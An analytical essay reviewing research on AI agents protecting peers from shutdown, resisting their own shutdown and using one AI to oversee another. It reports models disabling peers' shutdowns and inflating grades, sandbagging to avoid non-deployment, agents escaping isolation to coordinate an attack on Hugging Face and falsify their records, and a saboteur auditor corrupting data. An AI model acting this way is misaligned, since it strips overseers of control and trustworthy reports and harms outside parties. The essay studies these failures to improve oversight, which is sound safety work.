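Potter and colleagues write in their abstract that models can "pursue unassigned goals which override those given by users". Potter was more cautious after the first reports appeared. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Potter as saying, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." Potter uses "peer-preservation" to describe an outcome, which is safer because all the experiments measure what models do, and several motives could lead to the same inflated score.

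One possible explanation is loyalty to other AI systems. According to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), the researchers raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity". The comparison with human employees is the best evidence against this explanation, at least for grading, because a model that favoured other AI systems should have protected the AI more than the human employee.

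A general reluctance to harm others fits that comparison better. It also fits Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals and the Stuttgart and Oxford finding about more final shutdowns. Kahn points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude rule out helping with actions that would "harm others". "Others" seems to mean humans there, but a model might apply the rule more widely. In the same document, Anthropic promises to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is serious.

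Reluctance to harm can't be the whole explanation, because it would lead agents to protect good and bad peers equally. The agents also seem somewhat partial to their partners.

### Imitation and awareness of being tested

John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that the findings were unsurprising because models learn from human data and "Humans are protective by default". The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers likewise think their agents reproduced behaviour and arguments from their training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the previous explanation, because a model could have learned a reluctance to harm others from human writing, as well as a habit of acting out stories about loyal robots.

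Role-play in the narrower sense should depend on how much the scenario resembles a story. A test could remove the trust scores and references to partners, and identify the peer only by a version number. If models then stopped protecting the peer, they had probably been role-playing in the original scenario.

Models may also protect a peer because they suspect a test and guess that they are expected to attempt a dramatic rescue. Tests of a model's own shutdown provide direct evidence of such suspicion. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with a shutdown. In 33% of them, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the researchers told it in advance to comply, it failed less often, but the share of failures in which it considered this rose to 89%.

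However, a model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently. Another paper on the University of Stuttgart list, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), is titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. In the peer experiments, some models behaved better when they thought someone was monitoring them, so they took that part of the scenario into account. But a model playing the part of a secret rescuer would also behave better when it thought it was being monitored.

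There is little evidence from real use so far. Rogelberg cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts (about 0.4%) where an AI system acted against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. The count covers misbehaviour of every kind, with no separate rate for protecting other models.

### Unclear instructions

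The most successful challenge to earlier claims about shutdown resistance concerned prompt wording. Google DeepMind used a version of the earlier maths test, in which asking for the next problem triggers the model's shutdown, and counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied, out of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
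| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The researchers conclude that the models resisted because they couldn't tell whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

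Clearer wording doesn't always work so well. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials after another team made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Putting shutdown above "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a model's obedience to a clear order doesn't explain why it resisted without one. The model may have inferred that staying on would help it finish its task, but given more weight to the explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find this way. The objection is a good reason not to treat the problem as solved, but it doesn't make the original result evidence of a general drive to survive, since a model could resist shutdown just to finish one set of maths problems.

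This explanation doesn't directly apply to protecting peers. Shutdown stops the task in the maths test, but in the peer tests finishing the task brings about the shutdown, so a model that aimed only to finish would grade honestly and let the peer be shut down. Dawn Song, who led the peer research, also told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the task. Google DeepMind had found in other research that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once such language was removed.

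The model could also have misunderstood the file tasks in a different way. The user asks it to move recent files off a server that is about to close, but never says that the peer's weights should be destroyed. A careful employee might also save a large, irreplaceable file that the rules seemed to have overlooked. This would be a weak explanation for turning off a shutdown setting, and it can't explain why a model would be honest only when monitored.

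The models' written reasoning is also evidence that they were not simply confused. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved during the replication, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a justification. Another language model classified the reasoning, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya show that apparent self-preservation can depend on how the prompt is written. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly at arithmetic about 60% of the time after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. But the prompt also contained a sentence that could suggest the user wanted the model deployed. When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the note about consequences less prominent, the rate fell to between 4% and 7%, close to the model's ordinary error rate.

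They also advise against hints that push a model towards the behaviour under study. The peer experiments contain at least one, because they include information about how well the grader gets on with the model it is grading, which isn't needed for grading. This hint may explain much of the extra protection for good peers. It's less likely to explain the protection of bad ones, since a record of hostility should make the grader less protective.

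The obvious next test is to tell the model that the user knows the peer will be deleted, wants this, and forbids interference. The Stuttgart and Oxford team may have done something close to it. ZUERST!'s *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026) reports that an explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not end it, that describing the shutdown as routine also reduced it, and that the agents had no task that the shutdown would interrupt. ZUERST! is a far-right magazine and a weak source for a scientific result. If its account is accurate, unclear instructions explain only part of the sabotage.

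## Using one AI system to oversee another

A model that inflates a failing peer's grade would make a poor overseer, but AI companies plan to have models watch other models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI expects models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. The simplest arrangement pairs a worker that does a task with an overseer that watches the worker and can stop it. For example, a worker might update a company's servers while an overseer reads each command before it runs.

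### Four ways a pair can fail

The worker may gain by weakening the overseer. If being stopped reduces its reward, it has the same incentive as an agent in Gathering that loses apples during a time-out, and disabling the overseer once could prevent every later stop. Hiders in the hide-and-seek experiment locked away the seekers' ramps, and Anthropic's agents disabled each other's accounts in the conflict over the Python program. Neither experiment included an overseer with legitimate authority, so we don't know how often a worker would treat an overseer this way.

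The overseer may gain by stopping the worker too often. The best evidence comes from the commons game, where the lone armed agent kept the others away from its apples. Language models can also be too suspicious when they have nothing to gain. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, twelve agents built a game together, knowing that any of them might secretly be a saboteur that day, and one of them, DeepSeek, "went entirely paranoid".

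The overseer may be reluctant to stop the worker, as in the peer-preservation experiments, where one model disabled a peer's shutdown in nearly every run. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models are also more lenient when judging actions they produced themselves. In one setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch written after a prompt injection (an instruction an attacker hides in material the model reads).

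Finally, the worker may learn from the pattern of stops. Bob's car learned to tailgate because Adam braked only when there was room. Similarly, without aiming to avoid oversight, a worker could drift towards situations where its overseer rarely intervenes.

### How the overseer's reward affects its decisions

A small example shows how the same overseer could stop a worker too often or too rarely, depending on its reward. Suppose a harmful action costs the owner 100, and a stop prevents the harm but always costs 5 in delayed work. If an action has probability q of being harmful, the owner wants the overseer to stop it when

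100q > 5

or when q is above 5%. Out of 1,000 actions, say that 900 have a 1% chance of being harmful, 80 have a 10% chance and 20 have a 60% chance. The overseer knows these probabilities and maximises its own reward.

| Overseer's reward | Stops when q is above | Stops | Harmful actions let through | Cost to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 per harmful action, −5 per stop | 5% | 100 | 9 | 1,400 |
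| −100 per harmful action, nothing per stop | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| −10 per harmful action, −5 per stop | 50% | 20 | 17 | 1,800 |
| −100 per harmful action, −65 per stop | 65% | 0 | 29 | 2,900 |

The first overseer faces the same penalties as the owner. The second has no penalty for stopping actions, so it stops all of them. The third receives only a tenth of the penalty for harm, perhaps because people rarely trace harm back to it. The fourth receives an extra penalty of 60 per stop, which could represent reluctance to stop a peer, and it allows even the riskiest actions.

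An overseer that competed with the worker could also stop everything. If it bore the owner's full costs but gained more than 5 each time the worker stood still, stopping the worker would always give it a net gain. The worker would then have the strongest reason to disable it, so the second failure can cause the first.

### The OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared store of software packages. They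 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tests that were impossible to pass as intended, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also tried to falsify the record of their own actions, with limited success.

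Some agents gave up their own task for the group. In what METR calls "self-risking experiments", agents tried things that could crash their run or make them fail, so that the others could learn. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed.

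This is almost the opposite of shutdown resistance, but it isn't clearly altruism, because many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and thought they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to pass, dropped a risky experiment minutes before submitting because the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit to the others. Still, a test only for self-preservation would have missed agents that ended their own runs to help a group break the rules.

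The agents also let each other stop them with messages such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The system didn't always work, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a plan.

The agents were much less inclined to involve people. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that this wasn't their task, and others found no easy way to do it. People therefore can't rely on an agent to report misconduct it notices unless they have given it that job and a way to do it.

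Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse to hack, so the incident doesn't show how the agents would have behaved with monitoring on. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which it says are often unreliable.

### When nobody in a team takes responsibility

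Teams of agents can also cause harm without breaking any rules. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. A team of agents using the same model scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

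Some team members raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Ignoring or excluding a critic weakens it about as effectively as switching it off. The gap between teams and single agents depends on the model, however. Shen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one of its tasks, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500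 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught fewer cases than those written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught an estimated 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. More careful runs might also have differed in other ways, so the adjustment alone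 doesn't prove the cause.

The experiments with remedies support the same explanation. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. Having a safety lead, one coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, helped with most models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification alone didn't lead to more testing, so it probably helped by making the coders more cautious about their own parts.

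In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The same combination worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. All the teams used Claude models and shared a goal, so the remedies might not work with other models or against an agent that opposes the goal.

### A saboteur in the team

In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, the blogger computationalphilosopher had six copies of an OpenAI model carry out a scientific study together. In six of the eleven runs, one copy had secret instructions that would corrupt the results.

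In one run where the saboteur was producing data, the auditor spotted the problem in the saboteur's code. The coordinator repeatedly demanded a correction, the saboteur refused, and the team left the saboteur's data out. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur each wrote programs that kept overwriting the other's changes, though nobody had told them to.

The worst result came when the saboteur was the auditor. It used its authority to change the other agents' code, and its corrupted data ended up in the final version. Six runs with one small model aren't enough to show how common any of this is, but they illustrate the danger of giving an overseer broad powers without a check.

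### Shared rewards and learning rules

One way to prevent conflict between a worker and its overseer is to give them the same reward. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this approach. At each step, the worker chooses whether to act or ask, and the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee. The overseer can change or stop an action only if the worker asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee. Both receive a large penalty for an unsafe action and a small one for each request and each act of oversight, so the worker can't gain by avoiding oversight unless the overseer gains too.

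Overman and Bayati trained such a pair on a small grid with lava. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring later steps, involving the overseer reduces the expected penalty if it lowers the chance of an unsafe move by more than 0.2/50, or 0.4 percentage points. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely and used oversight on about 28% of steps. The overseer had no information about the goal and only made random moves that avoided immediate danger, so an overseer can be useful without being as skilled as the worker.

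In another experiment, two copies of a language model, a worker and an overseer, were trained on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In risky situations, the worker asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer chose to oversee 99.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% and 2.7% in safe situations. However, the overseer couldn't stop a worker that didn't ask, a model played the human, and the designers had to specify in advance what was risky.

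The guarantee also becomes weak if the two rewards differ. If each side has a private reward of up to κ per step in either direction, a change that benefits the worker could cost the human as much as

4κ / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 40, almost as large as the penalty for entering the lava. The actual loss may be much smaller. A pair with different penalties for asking and overseeing still learned to avoid the lava.

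Even with a shared reward, agents that would each defer to a fallible human when acting alone may override the human when acting together. A shared reward could also make an overseer too compliant. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other in the Hugging Face incident partly because they had been trained to work under a coordinating agent.

Learning rules that ignore stops, for example by dropping interrupted steps from training, affect only what a worker learns about stops through training. The OpenAI agents ran in containers, or closed environments, that sometimes reset without explanation. The agents logged these resets and tried to predict the next ones, but were often wrong. There is no sign that an overseer caused the resets, but the agents could have studied an overseer's stops in the same way. They passed on what they learned in messages rather than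 through training, so a different learning rule wouldn't have prevented this.

### Where to put the switch and which model to use

If the switch is outside the environment the worker can act on, the worker can't disable it, however much it would gain by doing so. The saboteur and the coordinator could keep overwriting each other's work because both could edit the same files. A coordinator able to withdraw the saboteur's access could have stopped this.

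The Hugging Face attack also slowed greatly when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. All eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. METR thinks an outside process probably ended these runs but doesn't know why. If so, the agents' elaborate coordination didn't protect them from a shutdown mechanism they couldn't reach.

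But it is hard to be sure that a switch is out of reach. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but overlooked the package store. It replaced the store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents were using new boards by 8 July. Even a switch that agents can't reach is no use if the overseer is reluctant to press it.

Using a different model as the overseer should reduce leniency. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were most lenient when judging actions they had just generated, and less so when judging actions by other models or people. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family.

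An overseer from a different model family may also have different blind spots from the worker. Suppose the worker makes 100 harmful mistakes and the overseer independently misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. If the overseer instead shares the blind spots behind half of the mistakes, it misses those 50 and 5 of the other 50, so 55 get through. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, have more errors in common.

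But it also found that accurate models share more errors in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so the benefit of choosing an overseer from another family may shrink. Using a different family may also do little to reduce reluctance to stop a peer, since models protected a human employee about as much as they protected another AI.

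Investigators who use AI models face the same problem. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity being studied. METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if the model's analysis was misleading.

### Testing the pair and keeping a human in charge

Testing the worker and overseer separately isn't enough. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news recommender, so neither its results as a single agent nor its results on another team task would have predicted how a team would behave. *Self-Attribution Bias* adds that developers may overestimate a monitor if they test it on a fixed set of other models' actions and then use it to judge its own actions. A better test would have the overseer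 judge the actions of the worker it will watch.

Such tests are still rare. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of only two multi-agent evaluations in the reports that companies publish about their models: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. The number of possible combinations is also a problem. Five models can form 25 pairs of worker and overseer, but they can fill the nine roles in the sepsis team in almost two million ways. A test of one pair couldn't reproduce what 1,200 agents did over several days.

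A human with the final say can settle disputes between the two systems and correct an overseer that intervenes too often or too rarely. Many agents in the Python conflict asked a human to step in, but those in the Hugging Face incident didn't. So developers probably need to tell agents when to contact a person and give them an easy way to do it.

However, people can't read everything. METR's three investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days and still couldn't follow up every lead. A person who sees only what the overseer passes on depends on its judgement, and wouldn't learn about a worker the overseer had decided to protect. People would depend on the overseer less if they also checked a random sample of the actions it allowed.

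### Do results from games apply to real overseers?

Most AI monitors today are trained separately from the models they watch, not in competition with them. A typical monitor is a language model that a company has instructed to review another model's actions. In games such as Gathering and the commons game, an agent can collect more apples by temporarily removing a rival. A monitor gains nothing similar when the model it watches stops, so results from these games may transfer poorly.

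This objection applies most to the evidence that overseers stop workers too often, which comes mostly from agents competing for apples. It hardly affects the evidence that overseers can be too reluctant to stop workers, which comes from language models that had nothing to gain from the worker. It applies partly to the risk that a worker will weaken its overseer. Claude agents sabotaged rivals without having trained in that environment, but those rivals were blocking their work and had no authority over them.

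The games may become more relevant if companies start training agents together in more complex ways, as Anderson expects. A worker can also adapt to an overseer that never learns, if the overseer's judgements are part of the worker's training. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader may then only make bad behaviour subtler, if that behaviour still earns a high reward.
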